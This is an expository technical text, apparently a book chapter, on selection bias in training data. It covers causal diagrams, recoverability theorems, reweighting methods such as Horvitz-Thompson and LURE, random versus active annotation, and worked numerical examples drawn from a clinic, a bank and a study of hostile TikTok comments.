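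Castro and colleagues classify selection processes in medical imaging by the arrows they add to a causal diagram, in which X is the image and Y is the target, such as a diagnosis.

| Type | Arrows | Examples | Effect on the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Uniform subsampling | None |
| Image | X → S | Choosing scans by visible anatomy, discarding noisy scans | Different mix of patients or image quality |
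| Target | Y → S | Hospital admission, filtering by disease, quality control of annotations, class balancing | Different share of each outcome |
| Joint | X → S ← Y | A curated benchmark that combines several of these | Spurious association between image and target |

The details of a project can move an example to another row of the table. For instance, annotators probably disagree most about images that are hard to read, so discarding disputed labels may add an arrow from X.

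Suppose the clinic's doctors test 50% of patients with the symptom and 10% of the others, choosing at random within each group. An engineer then keeps all the diseased patients and a random quarter of the healthy ones. The training set contains 1,000 diseased and 250 healthy patients with the symptom, and 60 diseased and 135 healthy patients without it. The disease is present in 80% of those with the symptom and 30.8% of those without it, the same shares as when the clinic tested 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy. Someone who asked only the doctors would draw X → S and miss Y → S.

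### Finding the paths between selection and outcome

In the skin-lesion case, doctors biopsy only what looks suspicious, so the diagram depends on what information they use. They examine the lesion through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for skin. If they judge only by the image that the model will receive, the arrows run from the disease to the image, and from the image through the doctor's suspicion to S. If they also ask whether the mole has grown recently, a second path runs from the disease through growth to S without passing through the image. If a dataset is described only as "biopsied lesions", either diagram could be correct.

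A rule known as d-separation combines the three shapes introduced earlier (chain, common cause and collider) to deal with longer paths. Given a set of variables to condition on, a path is blocked if either of these holds:

- it passes through a variable in the set that is not a collider on that path;
- it passes through a collider that is outside the set and has no effects, direct or indirect, inside it.

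If every path between S and Y is blocked, the two are independent given the set.

A simulation by Dockès and colleagues shows why the collider rule matters. The task is to predict the volume of a tumour, Y, from a value X computed from a CT image. The image also depends on M, the dose of a contrast agent given to make tissue visible, so that X = Y + M + noise. They compare three ways of selecting patients:

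- Selection at random changes nothing.
- Selection on the image, for instance by discarding scans with a weak signal, changes the mix of images but leaves P(Y | X) as it was.
- Selection on dose, with low-dose patients less likely to enter, changes P(Y | X).

In the third case, tumour volume has no influence on selection, and the selected tumours are as large, on average, as the rest. But the path S ← M → X ← Y has a collider at X, and a model that predicts Y from X conditions on it. Ignoring noise, an image value of 10 may come from a tumour of 8 with a dose of 2, or from a tumour of 5 with a dose of 5. When low doses are rare in the sample, that value comes more often from the smaller tumour, and the model underestimates volume. Selection can therefore bias the model even when neither the outcome nor a cause of the outcome affected selection. If the dose was recorded, including M among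 the inputs blocks the path.

### When the selected sample is enough

A quantity is recoverable if the available data and the assumed diagram determine it uniquely. Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl (2014) prove in *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* that, without outside data, P(y | x) is recoverable if and only if the diagram makes S independent of Y given X.

If S is independent of Y given X, the sample has the right outcome shares for every x that occurs in it, so it must contain every x of interest. This is part of positivity, which requires every kind of example in the target population to have a selection probability above zero. Lesions that never look suspicious are never biopsied, so biopsy data contain no information about them even if doctors used only the image to decide which lesions to biopsy.

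The other direction needs a pair of populations that look the same after selection but differ in P(y | x). For the diagram X → Y → S, Bareinboim and colleagues build the pair as follows:

- In the first population, half of the people have Y = 1, whatever their X. The selection probability is α for people with Y = 1 and β for the rest. Among selected people with any given X, the share with Y = 1 is (α/2)/(α/2 + β/2) = α/(α + β).
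- In the second population, the true share with Y = 1 is α/(α + β) for every X, and selection is random.

The second population also fits the diagram, because an arrow allows an influence but does not require one. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, both samples show 80%, while the true shares are 50% and 80%. Any method that uses only the sample, however large, must give the same answer for both populations, so it is wrong for at least one.

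In the collider case, X → S ← Y, P(y | x) is not recoverable either, since the diagram contains the same arrow from Y to S. Here even a complete record of the inputs in the annotation pool may not help. Consider two clinics, each with 4,000 patients who have the symptom and 6,000 who do not:

| | Tested, with disease | Tested, without disease | True share, clinic A | True share, clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
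| Symptom | 1,600 | 400 | 50% | 80% |
| No symptom | 480 | 1,080 | 10% | 30.8% |

Clinic A tests 80% of its diseased patients and 20% of its healthy ones. Clinic B tests 50% of patients with the symptom and 26% of the others, at random within each group. Their records are identical, with the same symptoms in the pool, the same number of tests in each symptom group and the same results. Both rules fit the diagram X → S ← Y, so nobody could tell from the diagram and the records which clinic the records came from.

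The theorem is about exact recovery, not the size of the error. Bareinboim and colleagues cover paths with a collider at X, like the one through the contrast dose, with an example in which the true share is 66.7%. By their formula, the share in the selected sample is always above that but below 69.3%, whatever the selection rates. Other numbers in the example could make the error larger. A failed test is therefore a reason to estimate the likely size of the bias before discarding a dataset.

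### Adding population data

Outside data can make P(y | x) recoverable when the selected sample alone does not. Suppose some further variables C, together with X, block every path between S and Y. If the selected sample records C, and an unselected source shows how common each value of C is for each X, then

P(y | x) = Σ_c P(y | x, c, S = 1) × P(c | x).

The first factor comes from the selected sample and the second from the population. The formula splits each input group by C and averages the outcome shares of the resulting subgroups, weighted by their true proportions. It requires positivity for every combination of X and C.

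Suppose the clinic tests 90% of patients with a family history of the disease and 10% of the others, and now records the history.

| | Patients | Share with disease | Tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, family history | 1,000 | 80% | 900 |
| Symptom, no family history | 3,000 | 40% | 300 |
| No symptom, family history | 1,000 | 30% | 900 |
| No symptom, no family history | 5,000 | 6% | 500 |

Among tested patients with the symptom, 840 of 1,200 (70%) have the disease. Among those without it, 300 of 1,400 (21.4%) do. Both figures are too high because most tested patients have a family history. In the whole pool, only a quarter of patients with the symptom have a family history, so the formula gives 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 40% = 50%. For patients without the symptom, it gives 1/6 × 30% + 5/6 × 6% = 10%. Both results match the true shares.

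C must block every path between S and Y, but it need not include every variable that decided selection. Adding variables one by one can give the wrong answer, because conditioning on a collider opens a path. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that one check determines whether a suitable C exists. The check is whether S and Y are separated by X together with all the variables that are measured in both sources and directly or indirectly cause X, Y or S.

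Why not simply make family history an input? That also works, but the model then needs it for every future patient. Boeken, de Kroon and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for Selection Bias and Missing Response in Regression using Privileged Information*, study cases where this is too expensive. A bank may pay for expert advice on some loan applications, for example, and let the advice influence which loans it grants, but want a model that works without the expert. Their method, repeated regression, has three steps:

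1. Fit a model of Y from X and C on the selected sample.
2. Use it to predict Y for everybody in an unselected dataset that contains X and C.
3. Fit a second model that predicts those predictions from X alone.

The second model averages over C using its population distribution, as the formula does. The method also works when C is continuous and summing over its values is impractical. In one simulation, the outcome was observed in 123 of 400 cases, and cases with low values of C were more likely to be observed. Because higher values of C raised Y, an ordinary regression on the 123 cases was biased downwards.

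Boeken and colleagues also discuss a dataset of women tested for cervical cancer at a hospital in Caracas, who may have come because of symptoms. Correcting for this selection would require a random sample of the population, but the women sampled would only have to report their symptoms and the model's inputs, which they could do in a questionnaire. Labelling a random sample would require biopsies or similar examinations for women with no medical reason to have one.

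### What survives when the outcome affects selection

Even if P(y | x) is not recoverable, part of the relation between X and Y may be. Take the formula for P(y | x, S = 1) from the previous section and divide its value for Y = 1 by its value for Y = 0. The common denominator cancels, which leaves

odds in the sample = true odds × P(S = 1 | x, Y = 1) / P(S = 1 | x, Y = 0).

If selection depends only on the outcome, the last fraction is a constant, k, so every patient's odds are k times too high. In the clinic that tests 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy, k is 4.

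| | True odds | Odds among the tested | True log-odds | Log-odds among the tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.39 |
| No symptom | 1/9 | 4/9 | −2.20 | −0.81 |
| Comparison of the two | Ratio 9 | Ratio 9 | Difference 2.20 | Difference 2.20 |

The odds ratio, which compares the odds of disease with and without the symptom, is 9 before and after selection. On the logarithmic scale, selection adds the same amount, log 4 ≈ 1.39, to every patient. The order of patients by risk therefore stays the same, and a clinic that only wants to find its hundred highest-risk patients needs no correction. For actual probabilities it has to subtract log k, which it can find in several ways:

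- **Known selection rates.** An engineer who kept all the diseased and a quarter of the healthy knows that k = 4.
- **Known prevalence.** The odds of disease among all tested patients are 2,080/1,480 ≈ 1.41. If a health survey shows that 26% of the population has the disease, the population odds are 0.26/0.74 ≈ 0.35, and dividing gives k = 4.
- **Known inputs.** Among the tested, 76.9% of diseased and 27.0% of healthy patients have the symptom. Selection on the outcome alone leaves these shares unchanged. If 40% of the whole pool has the symptom, the prevalence p must satisfy 0.769p + 0.270(1 − p) = 0.4, so p = 0.26 and k is again 4.

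The third method fails if the inputs are equally common in both classes, and it is imprecise if they are nearly so. In a related result, *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2011) shows that if the odds ratio is recoverable, knowing the distribution of X is enough to also recover the risk ratio and the risk difference.

Epidemiologists have long relied on this property in case-control studies, which recruit patients with a rare disease and a similar number of people without it. Krautenbacher, Theis and Fuchs note in *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies* (2017) that this recruitment leaves the slopes of a logistic regression intact in large samples if the form of the model is correct, so only the intercept needs adjusting. In a two-phase study, researchers also recruit extra people with a rare exposure, so selection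 depends on both X and Y, and adjusting the intercept is no longer enough.

How far can selection depend on both before the odds ratio changes? Let s(x, y) be the selection probability. Then

odds ratio in the sample = true odds ratio × s(1,1) s(0,0) / (s(1,0) s(0,1)).

If the clinic tests 50% of patients who have the symptom, the disease or both, and 10% of the rest, the factor is (0.5 × 0.1)/(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.2. The odds ratio among the tested is then 1.8 instead of 9, and the symptom looks like a much weaker sign of disease than it is.

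The factor is 1 whenever s is the product of a part that depends only on x and a part that depends only on y. Selection in two separate stages can produce this factorization, as it did when the doctors chose patients by symptom and the engineer then balanced the classes. The odds in that training set were 1,000/250 = 4 and 60/135 = 4/9, a ratio of 9. A diagram with a single S would show only a collider and hide the factorization. With one indicator per stage, a theorem in *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling*, by Didelez, Kreiner and Keiding (2010), lets us consider the indicators one at a time. The odds ratio is unchanged if each indicator is independent of either X or Y, given the other variable and the indicators not yet considered.

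Didelez and colleagues also show how matched case-control studies, which seem harmless, can go wrong. In these studies, researchers choose healthy people who resemble the patients in some respect, such as age, so selection depends on both the disease and age. The odds ratio can be recovered if the analysis conditions on age, but generally not if it ignores age, even when age is unrelated to the exposure in the population. Didelez and colleagues reanalysed an age-matched study of hormone therapy and brief interruptions of blood flow to the brain. After conditioning on age and other variables, they found an odds ratio of 1.90 for former users compared with women who had never used the therapy. They could not recover the association between age and the disease, because the matching had removed it from the data.

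### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work mostly estimates the effect of an intervention, which is harder than prediction because a common cause of X and Y can distort the answer even without selection. Hafer and Marx (2025), in *Regression-Based Estimation of Causal Effects in the Presence of Selection Bias*, handle both confounding and selection bias for continuous variables. In their example, a bank wants to know how income affects loan default, but it observes repayment only for loans it granted and has no record of applicants' financial literacy, which affects both income and default. They assume that job type blocks the path through financial literacy, and that spending and loan details help block the path to selection. With unselected data on income and these other variables, the effect is recoverable, and they estimate it with two regressions in sequence.

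*Recover Experimental Data with Selection Bias using Counterfactual Logic* (2025) deals with experiments whose participants are a selected group. When the result for the population can't be recovered from their data alone, the paper's algorithm uses the causal diagram to identify which variables would also have to be measured without selection. One of these might be as simple as gender, which could be taken from a census.

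In *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026), Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues replace detailed knowledge of the diagram with assumptions about the shape of the distributions. They find that average treatment effects can then be identifiable even when the outcome affects selection. This does not contradict the 2014 theorem, which allows distributions of any shape.

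For example, if two normal curves have different averages, the ratio of their heights grows without limit in one of the tails. Selection probabilities that always lie between, say, 10% and 100% can change this ratio only by a limited factor, so they cannot make one curve look like the other. The method therefore depends on rare, extreme values and does not help with a yes-or-no outcome like the clinic's, which has no tails. Qiu and colleagues tested their estimators on real records of body mass index and diabetes from 10,000 people, with a simulated outcome and a selection rule that kept about 2,500 of them. The estimators removed much, but not all, of the bias.

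### When the diagram is wrong

All the results so far depend on the diagram being correct. A wrong diagram can lead analysts to skip a needed correction or make a harmful one. Suppose the clinic tests 80% of the diseased and 20% of the healthy, but its analysts believe that testing depends only on the symptom. Their records show tests for 50% of patients with the symptom and 26% of the others, a pattern that a symptom-based rule would also produce. They therefore make no correction and accept disease rates of 80% with the symptom and 30.8% without it, when the true rates are 50% and 10%.

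Now suppose the doctors do choose by symptom, testing 50% of patients with the symptom and 10% of those without it. The disease rate among the tested is 41%, well above the 26% in the population. An analyst who attributes the difference to selection by outcome and corrects for prevalence will divide the odds of disease in both groups by about 1.96. The sample's disease rates were already correct, at 50% with the symptom and 10% without it, and the correction lowers them to 34% and 5%.

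Such mistakes seldom show up in the selected data. As Boeken and colleagues point out, nobody can test whether Y is independent of S when Y is missing for every example with S = 0. Bareinboim and colleagues mention special patterns of dependence among variables that reveal selection, but regard them as exceptions. Liu and colleagues offer only approximate diagnostics for their medical models. To check positivity, they compare estimated selection probabilities in the selected and target data with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. These estimates can use only the recorded selection variables.

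Researchers can use selected data to test some independences but not others. Didelez and colleagues imagine a study of hearing loss that selects people by age and by whether they have the condition. The data can show whether sex and exposure to loud music are independent among people of the same age and hearing status, but generally not whether they are independent in the population. If hearing loss is rare, researchers can test the latter approximately by using the people without it to represent everybody.

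Outside facts are more useful for testing a diagram. The first group of analysts believed that 80% of patients with the symptom and 30.8% of the others had the disease. Since 40% of the pool has the symptom, this implies a prevalence of about 50%, which a survey showing 26% would contradict. The analyst who attributed selection to the outcome can run a similar check. If selection depended on the outcome alone, the symptom rates among the tested would imply that 73% of all patients have the symptom, but the clinic's own records show 40%. A diagram can pass such a check and still be wrong, because the number of patients with the symptom and the number with the disease don't determine how many have both, and a selection rule that depends on symptom and disease together could fit many answers.

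## Randomising which examples are annotated

A causal diagram of selection relies on people's accounts of how they chose examples, and the selected data rarely reveal a mistake in the diagram. Choosing at random is safer for developers who can still decide which examples to annotate, because they build the selection mechanism themselves and so know what determines S.

### Why a lottery works

Suppose a computer gives every patient in the pool a random number between 0 and 1, and the clinic tests everyone whose number is below 0.4. The random number is then the only cause of S, and it is unrelated to symptoms, disease or anything else about the patient. The causal diagram therefore has no other arrows into S. This removes backdoor paths such as S ← Z → Y, even when nobody has thought of Z, and it removes the collider X → S ← Y. The test does not change whether a patient is ill, so there is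 no arrow from S to Y either, and S is independent of both X and Y.

When patients are chosen for annotation uniformly at random, the selection probability P(S = 1 | x, y) is the same for every patient. It therefore cancels against P(S = 1) in the formula for the selected distribution, which leaves P(x, y | S = 1) = P(x, y), the distribution in the pool. The covariance between loss and selection probability is also zero for every model, because the selection probability is constant. The target of training on the selected sample is therefore the model with the lowest risk in the pool, even if that model is too simple to capture the true relationship between x and y.

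Patients have to be chosen by an actual random draw. If staff test whoever is in the waiting room, the day of the week, the patient's job and the severity of the illness can all influence who gets tested, even though the choice may feel random.

### A hidden cause

Suppose the clinic's doctors form a suspicion about some patients, perhaps from the way they look or describe their troubles, and never write it down. Call this suspicion Z. The doctors have it about half of the patients with the symptom and half of those without. They test 60% of the patients they suspect and 20% of the others.

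| | Patients | Share with disease | Tested | Tested, with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom, suspicion | 2,000 | 80% | 1,200 | 960 |
| Symptom, no suspicion | 2,000 | 20% | 400 | 80 |
| No symptom, suspicion | 3,000 | 18% | 1,800 | 324 |
| No symptom, no suspicion | 3,000 | 2% | 600 | 12 |

Of the 1,600 tested patients with the symptom, 1,040 (65%) have the disease, compared with 50% of all patients with the symptom. Of the 2,400 tested patients without it, 336 (14%) have the disease, compared with 10% of all patients without it. A flexible model trained on the tested patients learns probabilities of 0.65 and 0.14, which gives it a population risk of 0.164, when 0.154 is achievable.

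A lottery that tests 40% of all patients also uses 4,000 tests. On average, it picks 1,600 patients with the symptom, 800 of them diseased, and 2,400 without it, 240 of them diseased. The disease rates are again 50% with the symptom and 10% without it. The rates from any single lottery will differ slightly from these, but about 19 in 20 lotteries would give a first rate within two percentage points of 50%, and a similar proportion would give a second rate within one point of 10%.

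The doctors' scheme and the lottery leave almost identical records. Each tests about 40% of the patients with the symptom and 40% of those without it, so an analyst comparing the symptoms of tested and untested patients would find nothing wrong with the doctors' choice. The records differ only in how many of the tested patients turn out to be ill, and the analyst has no figure for the untested patients to compare that with.

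### Unequal but known probabilities

The doctors' suspicions are informative, so the clinic may not want to ignore them. It can keep the same testing rates and still select patients at random. Each doctor first records the suspicion, and a computer then selects suspected patients with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.2. This is stratified random sampling, in which each group, or stratum, has its own selection probability. There is again an arrow from Z to S, but Z is now in the data and the clinic knows the probabilities exactly.

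The clinic can therefore give each tested patient a weight of one divided by their selection probability, or about 1.67 for suspected patients and 5 for the rest. Among patients with the symptom, the weighted number with the disease is 960/0.6 + 80/0.2 = 2,000 out of 4,000, or 50%. Among those without the symptom, it is 324/0.6 + 12/0.2 = 600 out of 6,000, or 10%. This removes the bias, even though the clinic tested the same numbers of the same kinds of patients as the doctors did.

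Survey statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson method. Clémençon, Bertail and Papa (2019), in *Learning from Survey Training Samples*, applied it to training. For a pool of N examples with selection probabilities πᵢ, they minimise

(1/N) Σ ℓᵢ/πᵢ,

where the sum runs over the selected examples. Example i enters the sum with probability πᵢ and then contributes ℓᵢ/πᵢ, so its average contribution is ℓᵢ, exactly as if the clinic had tested everybody. The argument needs every πᵢ to be above zero, but it makes no assumption about why some examples have higher probabilities than others. Where nobody controlled the draw, an analyst has to estimate the probabilities, and the guarantee is then only as good as the estimates.

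Unequal weights can make the result less precise. Clémençon and colleagues prove an error bound whose main term grows with √(κ/n), where n is the number of selected examples and κ is the average selection probability divided by the smallest one. κ is 1 for simple random sampling and 0.4/0.2 = 2 for the 60/20 scheme, which therefore needs about twice as many tests for the same guarantee. The bound describes the worst case, and well-chosen unequal probabilities can improve precision.

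If the computer selects each patient independently, the total number of tests varies, with a standard deviation of about 45 in the 60/20 scheme. A clinic with a fixed budget can use rejective sampling, which amounts to repeating the whole draw until it yields exactly n patients. Discarding the other draws slightly changes each patient's probability of selection, so the weights must be calculated from the changed probabilities.

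When a sample over-represents some examples, its percentages need to be weighted to estimate the rate in the whole pool, which is easy to forget. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) studied hostility to immigrants in 25,974 German TikTok comments. The language model GPT-5.2 first labelled 30.2% of them hostile. To give human annotators enough hostile comments, the researchers drew a sample of 5,000, aiming for 40 labelled hostile to every 60 others. With better instructions, GPT-5.2 labelled 21.8% of the pool hostile, which the researchers describe as close to the 21.7% that humans found in the evaluation set. But the evaluation set came from the enriched sample, and if it kept the 40/60 ratio, the human figure for the whole pool should be lower. For instance, if humans found hostility in 5% of the comments first labelled not hostile, they must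 have found it in about 47% of those first labelled hostile. Weighting these rates by each group's share of the pool gives an overall rate of about 18%.

### A random share inside a targeted scheme

Randomising every decision can cost too much. A bank that gave out all its loans at random would lose a lot of money, but it can approve a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise reject.

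Suppose 10,000 people apply for a loan. The bank approves the 6,000 with the best scores, of whom 300 default. Of the other 4,000, 1,000 would default if they got a loan, but the bank does not know this. It approves a random 200 of them (5%), and about 50 default. Each of the 200 has a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, so they represent 4,000 applicants and about 1,000 defaults. Adding the 300 defaults among regular borrowers gives about 1,300 defaults among 10,000 applicants, which matches the true rate of 13%. Without the random approvals, the bank would see a default rate of 5%, and no weights could correct it, because 4,000 applicants would have a selection probability of zero.

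The estimate is imprecise because each of the 200 borrowers represents 20 applicants. The number of defaults among the 200 typically varies by about 6, which becomes 120 after weighting, or 1.2 percentage points of all applicants. A larger random share would reduce this error but lead to more bad loans. The bank can also set aside some of the randomly chosen borrowers to test its models.

### Correcting cheap labels with random expert labels

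Language models can now label a whole pool at little cost, although with errors. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, combine such labels with a random sample of expert ones in a method they call design-based supervised learning. They first train a model g to predict the expert's label from the cheap label and other recorded features. Then they replace each document's outcome with

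Ỹ = g + (S/π)(Y − g),

where S is 1 if an expert labelled the document and π is the known probability of that. To keep a document's own label from influencing its prediction, they train g on other documents.

For a document without an expert label, Ỹ is the prediction. For one with an expert label, the formula adds the expert label minus the prediction, multiplied by 1/π to account for the errors on documents without expert labels. Since S/π averages 1, the two g terms cancel on average, so Ỹ has the right mean however bad g is. Suppose the estimate from a questionnaire is that 35% of the clinic's patients have the disease. The clinic tests a random 1,000 patients and finds that the questionnaire's figure is 9 points too high among them. Subtracting those 9 points gives a corrected estimate of 26%.

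Uncorrected labels can mislead badly even when they are accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, cheap labels were 90% accurate, but 95% confidence intervals for a regression based on them contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also estimated the frequency of various classes in real collections of about 500 documents, using 100 expert labels each. In two of these collections, the figures were as follows, with bias and error in percentage points:

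| | Misinformation | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the cheap labels | 77.6% | 56.6% |
| Bias, cheap labels only | 9.0 | 34.8 |
| Bias, corrected | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 95% intervals containing the truth, cheap labels only | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 95% intervals containing the truth, corrected | 96.2% | 94.8% |
| Typical error, expert labels only | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Typical error, corrected | 4.3 | 4.9 |

The random sample removes the bias, and the cheap labels add some precision if they are good enough. The toxicity labels were little better than guessing and added almost no precision, but they did no harm. Egami and colleagues designed the method to estimate relations in a corpus, not to classify single documents. But the same outcomes could serve as training targets under squared loss, because they have the same average as the true labels given the inputs. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) relates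 the method to prediction-powered inference, a family of techniques that correct a model's predictions with a smaller set of true labels.

Which documents should the experts see? Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use the same correction and give the variance of the resulting average as

(1/N) (Var(Y) + E[(Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1)]),

where f is the model that makes the cheap predictions. A large error on an example with a small selection probability is costly. The best selection probabilities are proportional to the model's typical error at each input. Suppose the clinic's model outputs 0.5 with the symptom and 0.1 without it, so that its typical errors (root mean square) are 0.5 and 0.3. With 1,000 tests, the best plan is to test 13.2% of patients with the symptom and 7.9% of the others, which gives a variance 6% lower than testing 10% of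 everybody. If the clinic gets the ratio the wrong way round, the variance is 20% higher.

Li and colleagues found the same risk when they estimated a candidate's approval rate from a Pew Research Center survey conducted after a US election. They deliberately trained the model on little data, so its estimates of its own uncertainty were poor. Choosing the people the model was least certain about was less accurate than choosing at random, because some people had extremely small selection probabilities. The confidence intervals remained valid, so the bad design made the estimate less precise but did not bias it.

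Their remedy is to mix the two designs, selecting each person with probability (1 − ρ)π + ρπ₀, where π₀ is the same for everybody. They choose the ρ with the lowest estimated variance, and prove that if they can estimate the best ρ accurately, the mixture is no worse than either design alone in large samples. In the Pew data, the mixture did better than both.

### Bias in active learning

In active learning, an algorithm repeatedly picks the examples whose labels are predicted to be most useful, often those about which the current model is least certain, and then retrains the model on the enlarged dataset. Its choices depend on the inputs and the labels already collected, but not on labels yet to be collected, so people's unrecorded suspicions cannot influence them. But the chosen examples have a different mix of inputs from the pool, so their average loss is not the pool's average loss.

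In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) point out that this bias remains when the pool and the labelled sample grow in proportion. They looked at 15 highly cited papers that used active learning to train neural networks on images. Two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected it.

Ordinary Horvitz–Thompson weights do not fit here, because the algorithm changes its probabilities after every draw and never picks the same example twice. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat each draw as a separate estimate. If the algorithm draws an example to which it gave probability q, then the loss on that example divided by q is an unbiased estimate of the total loss on all examples not drawn so far. Adding the known losses on earlier draws gives an estimate for the whole pool. Their preferred way of averaging these estimates, called LURE, gives the mth of M draws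 from a pool of N the weight

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If all remaining examples are equally likely to be drawn, q = 1/(N − m + 1) and the weight is 1. When 1,000 examples are drawn from a pool of 10,000, the first example drawn has a weight of 0.55 if it was twice as likely to be chosen as under uniform sampling, and 1.9 if it was half as likely.

These weights require q to be above zero for every remaining example, but many algorithms always take the examples with the highest scores, so the estimate omits the losses on examples they would never pick. Farquhar and colleagues suggest picking uniformly at random with a small probability ε, and otherwise taking the highest-scoring example. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) also mixes uniform draws into a scheme that updates its probabilities after each label. But *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review,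 calls such corrections fragile in practice. According to the review, choosing examples in batches makes the draws depend on one another, and the weights become extreme when the chosen examples differ greatly from the pool.

The weights work well for measuring the risk of a fixed model. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026), the unweighted estimate was biased over 1,000 trials, while estimates with LURE weights had a bias of about zero. The weights' effect on training depends on the model. Farquhar and colleagues found that they improved a linear regression but made a neural network with about 80,000 parameters slightly worse, even though the weighted estimate of the network's risk was more accurate.

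They attribute this to two errors that partly cancel. Active learning favours hard examples, which makes the training loss too high, while overfitting makes it too low. Weighting removes only the first error. A linear regression with enough data barely overfits, so little offsets the first error and weighting helps.

Does active learning produce better models than a lottery in the first place? Results from 2026 disagree:

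- In *BioDCASE* (2026), a competition on recognising animal sounds, a method that selects varied recordings scored 0.460, against 0.390 for random selection. The score averages precision over the course of training, with up to 500 labels for each of four datasets.
- In *Loss-Based Active Learning for Neural Abstractive Summarization* (2026), the advantage over random selection shrank as the budget grew. In one setting, random selection needed 1,600 examples to reach 90% of the performance of training on the full dataset, fewer than any other method.
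- Hakimi and colleagues tried four active-learning methods with up to 530 labels, and none reliably beat random selection.

The summarisation result suggests that active learning helps most when labels are very scarce. Hakimi and colleagues had already removed most irrelevant comments, which may have left less to gain from choosing examples carefully. A random sample also remains useful when the model changes. The biodiversity review notes that the gains from active learning do not reliably carry over to a different kind of model trained on the same labels, and recommends that datasets at least record how their examples were selected.

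### When biased selection does better

Kolossov, Montanari and Tandon (2023), in *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision*, argue that making the labelled sample match the distribution of the pool can waste labels. They start with a pool of unlabelled examples and a rough "surrogate" model that predicts their labels. They choose which examples to label based on the inputs and the surrogate's predictions, then train on those examples without weighting them to correct for the selection.

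A straight line through the origin shows why this can help. If y = θx plus noise, the variance of the estimated slope is the variance of the noise divided by the sum of x² over the labelled examples. Examples with a large x therefore tell us more about the slope than those near zero. Suppose x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the budget covers 10% of a large pool. Relative to labelling everything, the formulas of Kolossov and colleagues give these squared errors:

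| Design | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 1 |
| Simple lottery for 10% | 10 |
| Best unequal lottery for 10%, with weights | 7.5 |
| The 10% with x furthest from zero, no weights | 3.7 |

The weighted lottery also favours examples with large values of x, but then gives them less weight. Kolossov and colleagues prove that the advantage of biased selection over the best unbiased scheme has no upper limit. In one of their examples, where most values of x are small and a few are ten times larger, the advantage exceeds a factor of 30 when only a tiny fraction of the data is labelled.

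They also tested the idea on 34,345 images from a car driving through streets, using logistic regression to detect whether another car was visible. The surrogate was trained on a separate set 4.2% as large. Favouring images the surrogate was uncertain about gave a lower error than training on all the images, as long as they kept at least about 40% of them. Below 30%, a mild preference for uncertain images did much better than taking only the most uncertain ones. Favouring easy images was always worse than choosing at random here, although it was often the better choice in simulations with few examples for each input variable.

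All this holds only if selection does not change which model has the lowest risk. Selection based on x meets this condition in the straight-line example because the truth is a line. If the truth were x² for x between 0 and 1, labelling only the top 10% would produce a line that predicts about −0.9 at x = 0, where the right answer is 0. The result also assumes that selection uses only the inputs and the surrogate, so it does not justify selection by doctors who act on an unrecorded suspicion. Biased selection makes sense for someone with good reason to trust the form of the model, while random selection is safer for someone without one.

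### What a lottery leaves unrepaired

Random selection tends to make the annotated sample resemble the pool, so it cannot correct errors in how the pool was built. Hakimi and colleagues began with 277,902 comments and used a language model to discard those unrelated to immigration, which left a pool of 25,974. To check the filter, they had GPT-5.2 label 500 of the discarded comments, and it classified none as being about immigration. This is reassuring, but if the 500 were a simple random sample, the result would still be compatible with up to about 0.6% of the 251,928 discarded comments being about immigration, or some 1,500 comments. For comparison, GPT-5.2 labelled 5,651 comments in the pool as hostile. Hakimi and colleagues add that human annotators would provide a more independent check.

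Projects may avoid random selection altogether when the class of interest is rare. If one document in 1,000 belongs to that class, labelling 10,000 random documents will find only about ten examples. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) describes random sampling as the only unbiased way to find such documents, but too expensive when they are this rare. Projects therefore start from documents found in another way, such as by keyword search. A classifier trained on these may recognise only similar documents, and an algorithm that uses its scores to select documents for annotation may never select the other kinds. Projects cannot correct this directly because nobody knows which kinds are missing.

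Selection bias can also return after the draw. Suppose the clinic draws 40% of its patients at random, but only some of them turn up for the test. 90% of the patients whom the doctors suspect come, perhaps because the doctors urge them to, compared with 60% of the others. The tested patients with the symptom then include 720 under suspicion, 576 of them diseased, and 480 others, 96 of them diseased. Their disease rate is 56%, instead of the 50% it would have been if everyone drawn had come.

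Annotators who skip difficult items cause the same problem, and software can too. Hakimi and colleagues had a second language model label their pool, but it ran out of space before giving an answer on 136 of 25,974 comments, and they left these out of the training data. These comments probably needed more reasoning than most, so they are unlikely to be a random subset, though there are too few to matter much. A project that keeps the original list of drawn items can count the missing ones and try again to label them.

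A small random sample can be unrepresentative by chance. Only 6% of the clinic's patients have the disease without the symptom. A random sample of 20 patients has a 29% chance of including none of them, and a model trained on it could learn to predict that people without the symptom are never ill. With 100 patients, the chance falls to 0.2%. About 5% of 20-patient samples would also include four or fewer patients with the symptom, instead of the expected eight. The clinic can prevent this imbalance by stratifying the sample, randomly drawing exactly eight patients with the symptom and twelve without it, but it can't stratify by a characteristic that nobody recorded.

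### Why randomising a treatment is not enough

Randomising a treatment does not remove selection bias, as Bareinboim and colleagues stress. It deletes the arrows into the treatment but leaves the arrows into S, which cause selection bias.

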